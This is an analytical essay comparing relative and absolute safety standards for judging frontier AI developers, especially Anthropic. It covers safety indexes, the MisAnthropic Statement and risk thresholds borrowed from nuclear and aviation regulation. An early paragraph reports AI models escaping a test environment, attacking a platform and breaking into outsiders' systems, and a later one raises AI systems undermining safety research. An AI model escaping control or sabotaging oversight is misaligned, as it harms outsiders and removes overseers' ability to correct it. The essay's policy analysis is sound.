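# Relative and absolute safety standards in judging frontier AI developers

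## The two standards and the question they are meant to settle

A relative safety standard judges a company by comparing it with its competitors. An absolute safety standard sets a level of risk, the bar, that a company must not exceed, whatever its competitors do. People apply both to frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI systems at or near the highest capability reached so far, and the two standards often lead to different judgments of the same company. A common view is that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is more careful than its rivals but still not nearly careful enough. Neither standard alone settles whether someone with this view should work for Anthropic, buy from it, invest in it, praise it or campaign against it.

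### Frontier developers and what people fear from them

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind, usually trade the lead in capability. All three had released new models by mid-November 2026. In his newsletter *AI #195*, Zvi Mowshowitz put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one composite index of capability and three points behind it on another. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, grades developers' safety practices in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index covers these three companies and six more: Meta and xAI in the United States, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China, and Mistral in France. Some of the six are far behind the leaders, so the cutoff for any list of frontier developers is somewhat arbitrary.

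Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and society intend. It is hard partly because developers train modern systems on enormous quantities of text and feedback instead of writing their behaviour line by line, and training can leave a system with tendencies nobody chose. In 2026 OpenAI models coordinated to escape a secure testing space and attack Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share models, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the developers had not noticed. People disagree about how much such episodes prove. After Claude models broke into outsiders' systems, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the cause was a misconfigured test, not misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back, according to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms Zvi reprints.

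Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and says no such system exists yet. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, but the paper concedes that lines of code are a poor measure of progress, and people still chose the goals. The paper also accepts that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control, since people would play a shrinking part in making each new system and would depend more on their methods for monitoring and shaping it.

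The worst outcome considered in this debate is a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably severe and lasting loss. It would harm everyone, including people who had never used an AI product.

### Two airlines and one crossing

Suppose Airline A loses 1 flight in 100 and Airline B loses 1 in 200. B is twice as safe, so it ranks first on a relative standard. Now suppose that, under an absolute standard, no airline should fly if it loses more than 1 flight in a million, a figure chosen only for illustration. A's loss rate is 10,000 times that limit and B's is 5,000 times, so neither should fly.

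Someone who has to cross by air would still be right to choose B, because doing so lowers their chance of dying by 1 in 200. If two good airlines lose 1 flight in 10 million and 1 in 20 million, the ratio is again two to one, but choosing the safer one lowers the chance of dying by only 1 in 20 million, a hundred thousand times less. The ranking therefore matters most when both airlines are unacceptably dangerous, so the fact that both are dangerous is not a reason to ignore it.

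The choice depends on how much pressure the traveller is under to make the crossing. A traveller who can safely stay at home should do so, and the comparison between A and B then doesn't matter. If a fever at home kills 1 in 50 of those who stay, flying with B makes sense even for someone free to remain, but not if the fever kills 1 in 10,000.

Arguments about AI divide over whether it is possible to avoid the risk by stopping, and whether stopping would be safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable. "Infeasible" amounts to a claim that nobody can opt out of the risk. "Undesirable" amounts to a claim that opting out would be dangerous too, and he argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the world would forgo great benefits. These claims need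 separate evidence, and a reader could accept either without the other. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, so his position includes an absolute standard, though he puts no number on it.

Who is choosing also matters. A single passenger cannot ground an airline, but a regulator can ground both, and aviation regulators do not judge an airline's safety by comparing it with its competitors. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. Even if each passenger is forced to make the crossing, all of them acting through a government may not be. An engineer considering a job offer and a legislator considering a licensing bill can therefore accept the same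 risk figures and reach different conclusions without either being mistaken.

The airline example misleads in some respects. Airline passengers risk their own lives, whereas an AI developer risks the lives of people who never chose to take part. Buying one ticket on Airline B also doesn't change A's timetable or B's maintenance, but supporting an AI developer may speed up the whole field or improve its competitors' habits, and most of the problem is working out which effect is larger. Finally, there is a record of airline crashes but none of AI catastrophes. Williams and colleagues note that this makes a model's total risk harder to estimate than its marginal risk, the amount it adds to some stated baseline. This helps explain why people rely on comparisons, which are often the only evidence available.

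### Ranking, adequacy and support

Someone who calls Anthropic "the good one" may mean that it is safer than other developers, that it meets some fixed standard, or that it deserves support. People easily confuse these judgments, but each requires different evidence. Ranking developers requires only comparisons between them. Judging whether one is adequate requires a fixed standard and an estimate of risk to compare with it. Deciding whether to support one requires a forecast of what that support would change.

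A company can be, in Zvi's words, "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment", as the safety index shows. Seven outside experts graded the nine companies against absolute standards, and their grades also produce a ranking. Anthropic came first with 2.66 on the American grade-point scale, a C+, ahead of OpenAI on 2.28 and Google DeepMind on 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. On existential safety, which concerns preparation for catastrophe, the highest grade on the Future of Life Institute scorecard was a D+, which Anthropic received.

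The experts graded policies, disclosures and published research, and did not estimate any developer's probability of causing a catastrophe. A D+ therefore shows that informed people find a developer's preparations poor, but not how far the developer is from meeting a given safety standard. The panel does not look friendly to the developers, though. One of its seven members, David Krueger, later signed a public statement against Anthropic, as did the institute's chair, Max Tegmark.

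Both camps sometimes jump from one verdict to another. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, the company answered that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", as quoted in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. That answer compares Anthropic with other companies, but Coxon's charge was about whether safeguards are adequate. Anthropic also pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities, which comes closer to answering him. Critics jump the other way when they go straight from "unsafe" to "reject", as *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a November 2026 declaration against Anthropic, does in a single sentence. If the traveller really has to make the crossing, the fact that Airline B is unsafe is not enough reason to avoid it.

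Developers can also be judged by their own promises. They publish safety frameworks that set out which safeguards each dangerous capability requires, and outsiders can check whether they comply. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems approached a danger threshold. Broken promises are good evidence about whether to believe a company's next one, but weaker evidence about risk, because a company can fully keep a weak promise or make none. Z.ai has no published framework, so judging companies only by their promises would spare it the criticism that Anthropic attracts, which can't be the right result.

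### Who can give support, and in what form

Support covers anything that helps a developer compete: work, money, purchases, investment, public praise or favourable policy. Different people control each of these, and they have different alternatives if they withhold their support.

Job seekers probably have the most direct influence, because experienced AI researchers are scarce. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits came because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. Coxon used the same influence by leaving. He urged other researchers to think twice about their work and suggested that they take "this moment to call for different conditions", The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. As his second suggestion implies, employees can bargain as well as accept or refuse a job. The effect of refusing depends on who would take the job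 instead.

Customers pay for the next model and do not always reward caution. In a reply to Calvin that Zvi reproduces, Amodei complains that some competitors advertise looser restrictions on biology questions to win business from Anthropic.

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in a November 2026 share offering that valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*. It was the largest decision investors had faced so far. The National quoted Tegmark urging prospective buyers to think twice before risking "the lives of their loved ones". Buying new shares gives a company cash, while buying existing shares on the stock exchange pays another shareholder and helps the company only by supporting the share price at which it can raise money or pay its staff in stock. An investment can also be an endorsement. One commenter in an online discussion of Anthropic's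 early backers, *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, wrote that they mainly wanted to avoid signalling approval of the company's plans and safety views.

Donors seldom give to developers. They fund the training programmes, research institutes and advocacy groups around them, which affects how many skilled people go to work at a developer and how closely anyone watches it. Policymakers can help a developer with contracts or convenient laws. Calvin objects that Anthropic gave Congress a draft bill that would override significant parts of state AI law; Amodei replies that Anthropic backed SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, when doing so was politically dangerous. Campaigners praise and criticise developers, and have to choose targets. Attacking the most careful developer may shame it into doing better, or may take the pressure off the rest.

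None of these people faces an all-or-nothing choice. The same person could turn down a job at Anthropic, pay for Claude, and lobby for a law that would bind Anthropic and every other AI developer.

### The case on each side

Supporters of Anthropic start from the claim that frontier AI will be developed with or without it. Several companies can already build very capable systems, and if the most careful one withdrew, the others would carry on without its safety research or its influence on legislation. Supporters add that a frontier developer has leverage that an outside critic lacks, because competitors copy its better practices, an effect Amodei calls the "race to the top". They can also point to choices that cost the company money. By Amodei's account, Anthropic had its powerful Mythos-class models in February 2026 but held back general release until June, while selected partners used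 them for cyberdefence. A supporter can consistently call the present level of risk appalling, want binding rules for every developer, and believe that until such rules exist the world is better off if the most careful company has the best staff and the most money.

Critics reply that the developers help force the crossing. Coxon, quoted in Fortune (2026), wrote that people at Anthropic understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would act as responsibly. Any developer can reason this way about its rivals, which keeps the race going. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that if the best available practice is still woefully inadequate, it is not worth speeding up the field to spread it, and Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field. If nobody knows how to align a system more capable than people,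 careful and careless developers may produce much the same outcome. A reputation for safety can then do harm by drawing in conscientious researchers and investors who would otherwise have stayed out of the race. Some critics also hold that, whatever the forecasts, a company may not expose people to a serious chance of death without their consent, even if somebody else would probably do it anyway.

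## The argument that the least reckless developer is still unacceptable

Many critics of Anthropic agree that it is the most careful frontier developer and oppose supporting it anyway. They think the safest member of a dangerous group can still be too dangerous. Written out in full, their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. No one may impose more than a certain risk of catastrophe on people who have not agreed to it.
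2. Every frontier developer exceeds that risk or is on course to exceed it.
3. Supporting a frontier developer helps it continue.
4. No one should help a company do what it has no right to do.
5. Therefore no one should support any frontier developer, including the best one.

Critics usually leave premise 4 unstated, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

### Testing the premises

Almost everyone accepts some limit on the danger people may impose on strangers. The limit can't be zero, because anyone who drives a car puts pedestrians at some risk without asking them. People dispute the exact limit, but it hardly matters if the risk from AI is as high as some insiders believe. Joe Carlsmith researched AI risk for almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, before he left for a job at Anthropic in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he estimates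 a double-digit percentage chance that the technology such companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future. He thinks no private company should be in a position to impose a risk like that on everyone alive.

A limit on risk should take benefits into account. A doctor may give a patient a potentially fatal drug if it could also cure them, and supporters of AI expect the technology to speed up medical progress and make people richer. Carlsmith argues that these gains still do not justify the present risk of building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thinks this probably holds even for a purely selfish person, who would do better to wait at least a few years while safety research advances. His argument is weakest for people who are old or seriously ill and might die during the delay.

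It is also unclear what would count as agreement. No developer can ask eight billion people individually, so they would have to agree through political institutions. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on such systems until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. When a commenter asked Carlsmith why he had not signed it, he replied that he hadn't yet worked out what kind of public support to require beyond ordinary democratic decisions. Premise 1 is much weaker, and far easier to defend, if a licence from an elected legislature would count as agreement.

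Whether every frontier developer exceeds the limit depends on whether we judge the models now on sale or the ones developers are trying to build. According to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said after Coxon resigned that he considered today's models low risk but worried about future systems that improve themselves repeatedly. He also thought Anthropic was trying its best but was not clearly on track to solve alignment.

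Carlsmith finds every developer's preparations for superintelligent systems inadequate. He thinks the best available plan is either to get lucky and be able to control such systems without first making large scientific advances, or to have weaker AI systems make those advances very quickly. In the second case, researchers would struggle to check the work, and some of the AI systems might be actively undermining it. Researchers also could not learn by trial and error, because the failures that matter most would be catastrophic. Carlsmith has spent much of a year developing a plan of this kind, and he says that doing so made him more pessimistic.

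A supporter can still answer that Anthropic has not yet imposed this risk and could stop before it does. That answer depends on the company's willingness to stop, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. Premise 2 is therefore a forecast about what developers will do under pressure. The forecast is reasonable but less certain than critics often suggest.

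Premise 3 is plainly true of money and skilled work, which help a company continue almost by definition. It is harder to say whether the world would be safer if the company had less of them. Supporters argue that a developer that holds back alone falls behind while total risk stays about the same. The Center for AI Safety replies in *AI Safety Newsletter #69* that this produces a vicious cycle, in which looser safety commitments speed up AI development and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further. Both sides could be right. One company's restraint may achieve little, even though the risk stays high because every company reasons that way.

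Premise 4 is the weakest. Suppose every chemical plant in a region is so dangerous that the government should close it, but it doesn't. A safety engineer who takes a job at one of the plants helps keep it running, but may still make the people nearby safer. She would be wrong to refuse the job just because the plant ought not to exist. A more plausible premise is that no one should help such a company unless the help reduces the danger to the people at risk. The conclusion then becomes that no one should support even the best developer unless doing so lowers the total danger, which many of Anthropic's supporters would accept.

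### The MisAnthropic Statement

The most prominent recent attack on Anthropic's reputation is *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety published on 18 November 2026, a day before the company's shares began trading. In three sentences, the signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that recursively self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control while racing to build it first. They also accuse it of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. They declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

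The introduction explains that they single out Anthropic, although its rivals are in the same race, because only Anthropic presents itself as an AI safety company and uses that reputation for commercial and political ends. This is a fair reason to scrutinise Anthropic's claims more closely, but not to oppose it more strongly than a rival that behaves worse and makes no promises.

The National counted at least 80 signatories. They include Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the founders of the campaign group PauseAI, who want development to stop. They also include Guillaume Verdon, who used the name Beff Jezos when he founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible. Others, such as the physicist Sheldon Glashow and the mathematician Peter Scholze, are eminent in unrelated fields. Some have had commercial interests in AI, among them Igor Babuschkin,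 a co-founder of xAI.

The signatories are too varied for all of them to be endorsing the argument above. Someone who wants AI built as fast as possible is unlikely to believe that every frontier developer exceeds a fixed limit on risk. Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's executive director, told reporters that the signatories disagree on almost everything but see the danger in "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". The signed statement is therefore better evidence of wide distrust of Anthropic's growing power than of expert agreement about the chance of catastrophe.

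*Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026) lists the organisers' three charges. The charge about self-improvement is the best supported. Mint reported that Anthropic, in the filing for its share sale, described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next, and presented this as a potential competitive advantage. Tegmark contrasted the company's public warnings with what it tells investors "in private". If he meant the filing, "in private" is wrong, since anyone can read it. But the company does describe the same process to the public as a danger and to investors as an advantage. It may be both, and a company that believes this has a strong financial reason to discount the danger.

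The charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges is true of the pause promise. Amodei does not deny the change and defends it as necessary for flexibility. The word "quietly" is harder to justify, because Anthropic published the new policy. Heidy Khlaaf, a researcher at the AI Now Institute, called it "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business", as quoted in the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*.

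The lobbying charge is the most contested. The Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one California passed. The campaigner Mikhail Samin, who signed the statement, complains in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* that Anthropic mostly did not support SB 1047, an earlier California bill. Amodei and Samin could both be correct, since they are discussing different bills.

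Anthropic's draft federal bill gives the critics better evidence. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, defended the draft after it leaked to the press. He wrote that Congress should override state AI safety law only if it passes a very strong federal standard, and that the draft left states free to protect children and whistleblowers. He also promised to clarify that states could set standards for independent evaluators. He said another provision would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model that lacked adequate safeguards.

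In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi answers that the draft was not a very strong standard by any measure. He also thinks a company that circulates a bill shows what compromise it would accept. Anthropic proposed real limits on developers, but the draft would have removed many of the state laws that might bind the company, so calling the draft "self-serving" is at least partly fair.

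The signatories accuse Anthropic over its conduct and did not technically test its models, as the Brazilian magazine Exame noted in *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026). They also don't estimate the risk the company poses or specify a level it should meet. Their evidence is mostly about hypocrisy, which is weak evidence about risk, although "not a safe AI company" sounds like a judgment against an absolute standard.

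Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment. Later in November, Amodei replied at length on Twitter to a related accusation, that Anthropic plans to hand power over to AI systems. Zvi mentions the reply in *AI #196* and rejects the accusation, arguing that Anthropic has no plan at all. Amodei had already addressed much of the statement's substance in his October exchange with Calvin, where he conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft bill better.

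Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, written by an opponent of AI regulation, attacks the statement. It portrays the signatories as a faction that wants to stop AI development, which does not describe Verdon. But it raises a real difficulty for those who do want to stop it. Someone would have to enforce a global ban, and the article lists proposals from signatories' organisations to monitor AI chips and to give one international body an exclusive right to do critical frontier research. Those proposals would concentrate power too. Carlsmith supports a well-designed ban but also counts extreme concentrations of power among the risks it could make worse.

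Carlsmith had also answered the statement's conclusion a year before the signatories published it. He thinks that in a wiser and better coordinated world no company, including Anthropic, would be allowed to build superintelligence with present knowledge. But he denies that Anthropic should therefore shut down on its own, or that people worried about AI safety should refuse to work there. A rule about what society should permit doesn't determine how an individual should choose among unsafe options while legislators fail to act.

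### "Better us than them"

Carlsmith believes the only viable kind of justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else will build it anyway. He warns that people can also misuse this thought as an excuse for joining in the excitement.

Critics object that every competitor can claim to be the most careful. At most one can be, so most developers who use this justification must be mistaken. Anthropic may still be right, but this is a good reason not to take its word for it. Outside comparisons such as the *AI Safety Index* help, and they put Anthropic first. Anthropic would also need to be careful enough for its lead to change the outcome, and a better grade on published policies can't show that.

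The race resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by continuing whatever the others do, but if all continue, they end up worse off than if all had stopped. Some theories of rational choice recommend acting on the policy you would want everyone in your position to follow, which seems to mean that Anthropic should stop. Carlsmith replies that this only makes sense if the other parties reason similarly enough that your choice is linked to theirs. Some current and potential developers profess views suggesting that they would continue whatever anyone else did, so Anthropic's choice has no such link to theirs.

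Carlsmith's reply is convincing about those developers, but it leaves open how the rest would behave. If even one major rival would slow down in response, Anthropic would accomplish something by stopping. How much is an empirical question that his argument doesn't settle.

Other critics say none of this matters, because a rule against endangering people still applies when someone else is about to break it. Suppose six factories discharge poison into a river, and the town's water would stay dangerous even if the cleanest one closed. On this view, the cleanest factory still has no right to poison anyone, whatever the other five do.

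A supporter can reply that the rule exists to protect the townspeople, who might well want the cleanest factory to take customers from the others if they can't close all six. Critics answer that the factory should not decide for the townspeople what they would want, and that they would certainly object if the cleanest factory's success led the whole industry to expand. Amodei's admission that a leading developer accelerates the field makes the second answer a serious one.

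The rule against endangering people applies much more strongly to the factory than to its customers. The factory plausibly wrongs the town by discharging any poison at all, but it is much less plausible that a townsperson who needs the product does wrong by buying it from the cleanest source. Someone can therefore hold that Anthropic has no right to do what it is doing and still think that some kinds of support for it are justified.

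### Whether a good ranking misleads the public

Critics also worry that if people hear Anthropic is the safest developer, many will assume it is safe, and politicians may feel less need to regulate it. According to Exame, Hendrycks argues that a company can't convincingly present itself as safe while it weakens earlier commitments. Khlaaf says Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" in its marketing. She also thinks its focus on future catastrophes distracted it from present harms such as ordinary chatbot errors.

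More specifically, Samin accuses Anthropic of saying different things in public and in private. He says that it attracts talented people by talking publicly about alignment, much as OpenAI once attracted them with its nonprofit structure. In meetings with officials, he claims, its lobbyists differ little from OpenAI's on the risk from AI more capable than people. He offers no record of those meetings and urges employees to ask for themselves. Amodei argued in a public essay in June 2026 that governments should have the power to block model releases, but this does not refute Samin's claim about what the company says in private.

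Anthropic and its staff have also made statements that are not reassuring. In a March 2023 statement on AI safety, the company acknowledged that making powerful systems reliably safe was still an unsolved problem, as The Rundown AI recalls, and Hubinger's comments in 2026 were not good publicity. No one who reads these statements closely will conclude that the danger is under control. But many more people know Anthropic as "the safe one" than have read its warnings, so the critics are probably right that its reputation misleads some of them.

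The remedy is to state the relative and absolute verdicts together, as Carlsmith tries to do. He recognises that when people known for their concern about safety join Anthropic, others may trust the company too much, and he says he published his reasons partly to prevent that. He says he is substantially more worried about misaligned AI than he thinks is typical at Anthropic, and that he might be pushing harder for regulation.

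People can also support particular acts without endorsing the company. A campaigner can praise Anthropic for backing SB 53 while opposing its draft federal bill. This works well for praise, criticism and lobbying, and reasonably well for someone whose job is confined to safety research. It does not work for customers or for investors who buy new shares, because the company can spend their money on anything.

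### The best available and still insufficient

The middle position is that Anthropic is the best developer available but not good enough, and that some support for it is still justified. Zvi defends a version of the first two claims in his October 2026 post. He credits Anthropic with an unusual governance structure and bold stands that required real sacrifice, but he calls its safety culture relatively strong and still inadequate. He also doubts that its success at making very good models is entirely a good thing.

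Zvi thinks a person's opinion of Anthropic depends on which parts of its record they care about most and on what they think would be sufficient. If the problems are difficult but within reach of Anthropic's methods, he thinks the company looks very good. If the world mainly needs competent operations and people who care about safety, he sees shortcomings that Anthropic could probably fix. If the problems go well beyond that, he thinks things look grim for everyone. In that case Anthropic still ranks first, but that matters very little. So people who agree about everything Anthropic has done can disagree about whether it is adequate, because they disagree about how hard alignment is.

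The exchange between Calvin and Amodei in the same post illustrates this. Calvin's complaints include computing deals worth $500 billion, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules for models used inside the company. Amodei answers with sacrifices Anthropic has made. It refuses to sell to companies under Chinese government control, supports limits on exporting advanced chips to China, and runs biology safeguards so strict that biologists joke about them. Zvi agrees that these were sacrifices, though he thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations left Anthropic no choice.

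A company's sacrifices are good evidence that it means what it says, and so that it is likely to behave better than a rival that has made none. They are much weaker evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, because a company could give up billions in revenue and still be building something it can't control. Several of Calvin's complaints are about how fast Anthropic is moving. Amodei calls the conduct in the first few ordinary business, which it would be in a less dangerous industry.

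Carlsmith goes further than Zvi's post by explaining why a company that fails an absolute standard might still deserve help. He believes that Anthropic is net positive in expectation. He thinks frontier developers are unusually well placed to do certain good things, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. These include publishing alignment research on the most capable models, demonstrating alarming AI behaviour to the public, and pushing for appropriate regulation and pauses. He weighs them against Anthropic's part in intensifying the race, shortening the time for safety research, and building and releasing risky systems. He feels worse about the field when he imagines it without Anthropic, but admits that this comparison must account for what its staff would be doing instead, and that he is less sure of his conclusion than he would like.

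Carlsmith also separates the value of a company from the value of working there. As a rough rule, he thinks a new employee strengthens whatever the company is already doing, so joining a harmful company is usually harmful. Some jobs are exceptions, and he says he knows people doing good safety work inside institutions that he considers much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful overall. If he is right, showing that Anthropic does more harm than good would not show that every job there does.

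Carlsmith was about to become an Anthropic employee, so his concessions against the company deserve more weight than his judgement in its favour. That judgement rests largely on his intuition about a world without Anthropic, and he does not estimate the effects. He is also wary of any case for Anthropic that relies on the company doing the right thing at a crippling commercial cost. His caution now looks partly justified, because three months after he wrote, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. But Amodei says that Anthropic has also made costly choices since then, and that its public stance during its clash with the US defence department in February 2026 could have seriously damaged the company's future.

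This makes the middle position conditional. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out on its own and turn to advocacy or public alignment research, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. One commenter on his essay asked what would justify dropping out, and quoted an interview with Holden Karnofsky, who stressed that he was not speaking for Anthropic. Karnofsky said he would want no part in developing a system that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to.

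If the signs were unclear, Karnofsky said, his decision would depend on what a pause could achieve. If a company announced that it was stopping because its work was unsafe, it might persuade other companies to stop or lead to serious regulation. It might also look ridiculous while the race went on. He declined to name a capability level at which he would stop, so outsiders would have no threshold set in advance for judging when a company should.

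## Setting an absolute bar from the risks other industries accept

Karnofsky's reluctance to name a threshold is normal among people close to AI developers. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reported that developers did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. Regulators of chemical plants, reactors and airliners have published such limits for decades. Those limits are the obvious place to start, but they don't transfer directly, because each regulator chose its limit for a particular hazard, in units suited to that hazard. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, warns in a guide to nuclear risk that the same limits do not hold in every industry, since people accept some hazards more readily than others.

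### What a bar has to specify

An absolute bar has to specify which harm it limits. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates dangerous workplaces in Britain, states its numerical limits in terms of deaths in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, its 2001 guide to how it makes decisions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) limits deaths too, but according to its *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, it also proposed a limit on accidents that melt a reactor's core. A meltdown may kill nobody if the containment holds, but the agency wanted the extra limit because estimates of what happens after a meltdown were especially uncertain. The AI equivalent would be a limit on some step before catastrophe, such as a system escaping its developer's control. That limit could be looser than one on catastrophe, since not every escape would end in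 catastrophe.

The unit of a risk limit matters as much as the number. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for aircraft manufacturers, limits the chance of each kind of catastrophic failure to about 1 in a billion per flight hour. If an airliner flew non-stop for a year (8,760 hours), its chance of any one such failure would be about 1 in 114,000. With 100 possible kinds of catastrophic failure, its total chance would be about 1 in 1,100. That is a higher yearly risk than the NRC's proposed limit for a core melt, 1 in 10,000, although 1 in a billion sounds far stricter.

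A yearly limit on risk suits a machine that runs for decades at a steady level of danger, but it suits AI less well if most of the danger comes in a short period when somebody first builds a system able to escape control. A developer might then meet the limit on average while taking nearly all of its risk in a few months. The allowed risk also adds up over time and across developers. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year comes to about 1 in 100 over a century, and five developers exactly at the limit together impose about five times the risk of one. So a limit for AI should probably apply to the whole industry's total risk, which is then divided among developers.

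Regulators also set different limits for different groups of people. HSE suggests an upper limit on the annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom others impose a risk "in the wider interest of society". Extinction is a simpler case because everyone dies, so each person's chance of death equals the chance of the event.

Finally, a bar needs a rule about benefits. HSE describes three kinds. An equity-based rule gives everyone a right to a certain level of protection whatever the benefits. A utility-based rule weighs the cost of each precaution against the harm it prevents, and a technology-based rule requires the best available controls. HSE combines all three. Above its upper limit, it rules an activity out whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. Between that limit and 1 in a million per year, people tolerate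 the risk for the sake of the benefits, provided that the company makes it as low as reasonably practicable. Below 1 in a million, HSE usually asks for only reasonable precautions.

Ranking AI developers against each other most resembles the technology-based rule but is weaker, because the best of several competitors may still fall well short of the best anyone could do. HSE uses best practice to supplement its other rules and does not let it replace the upper limit.

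### How regulators arrived at their numbers

HSE justifies 1 in a million by comparison with ordinary life. Averaged over a lifetime, a person's risk of dying in a given year is about 1 in 100, so an extra 1 in a million hardly changes it, and people already accept risks of that size from gas and electricity. The upper limits are less principled. HSE says they came from the activities that are hardest to control and reflect international agreements, so they partly record what the most dangerous industries could manage. HSE also says they "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the death rate among construction workers was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. HSE calls the limits guidelines to be interpreted with common sense, and notes that what people tolerate may differ between peace and war.

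American nuclear regulators at first required designs that could survive certain hypothetical accidents but did not quantify the remaining risk. Nobody had a method for doing so until 1975, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission urged the NRC to explain what level of safety it was aiming for. In 1983 the NRC adopted safety goals for a two-year trial. One was that the chance of a core melt should normally stay below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year.

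Several groups had arrived at 1 in 10,000 by different routes. An industry group wanted accidents as serious as Three Mile Island to happen at most once in several decades across all the reactors it expected the country to have. Engineers at the reactor company General Atomics linked the same figure to the total projected lifetime of the American nuclear programme. The agency's advisers had already proposed it as a goal for large-scale fuel melt. They paired it with a separate limit on large releases because they doubted that anyone could convincingly demonstrate a much lower frequency, given the possibility of sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures.

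The final 1986 policy left out the core-melt number. It kept a rule that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to the risks of accidental death and of fatal cancer that people nearby already faced. It also proposed, for further study, a limit of 1 in a million per year on large releases of radioactive material. The core-damage figure remained a working tool, and NRC staff (1997) proposed it as a subsidiary objective for decisions about individual plants.

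Under the 1986 goals, the risks to society from nuclear power should also be comparable to or less than those of generating electricity by "viable competing technologies". This differs from comparing one reactor operator with another, because coal plants offer the public another way to get the same benefit. For AI, the equivalent question would be whether people could get the medical and economic gains from safer kinds of system, which is a harder test for a developer than beating its rivals on safety.

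Aviation's 1 in a billion standard comes from Concorde. In the 1960s British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about 1 per million flight hours and guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They decided that Concorde's systems should cause fewer than 1 per 10 million flight hours. Checking every possible failure against a combined total was impractical, so they assumed at most 100 kinds of catastrophic failure and gave each an equal share of the total, or 1 in a billion per flight hour. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record, but says it is not an accident-rate goal.

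The Concorde method would be a sensible way to divide an AI risk budget among companies or kinds of failure. It can't be used to set the size of that budget, because the officials who used it started from a known accident rate.

### How tolerance falls as deaths rise

Regulators worry about large accidents even when each individual's risk is low. They use a graph called an FN-curve, which plots how often accidents kill N or more people against N. HSE sets one point on the curve by treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 per year.

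The justification was political as well as technical. Parliament discussed studies of the chemical and fuel installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, and ministers decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. HSE based its criterion on that decision, but warns that the criterion may not be valid for very different dangers, such as a burst dam.

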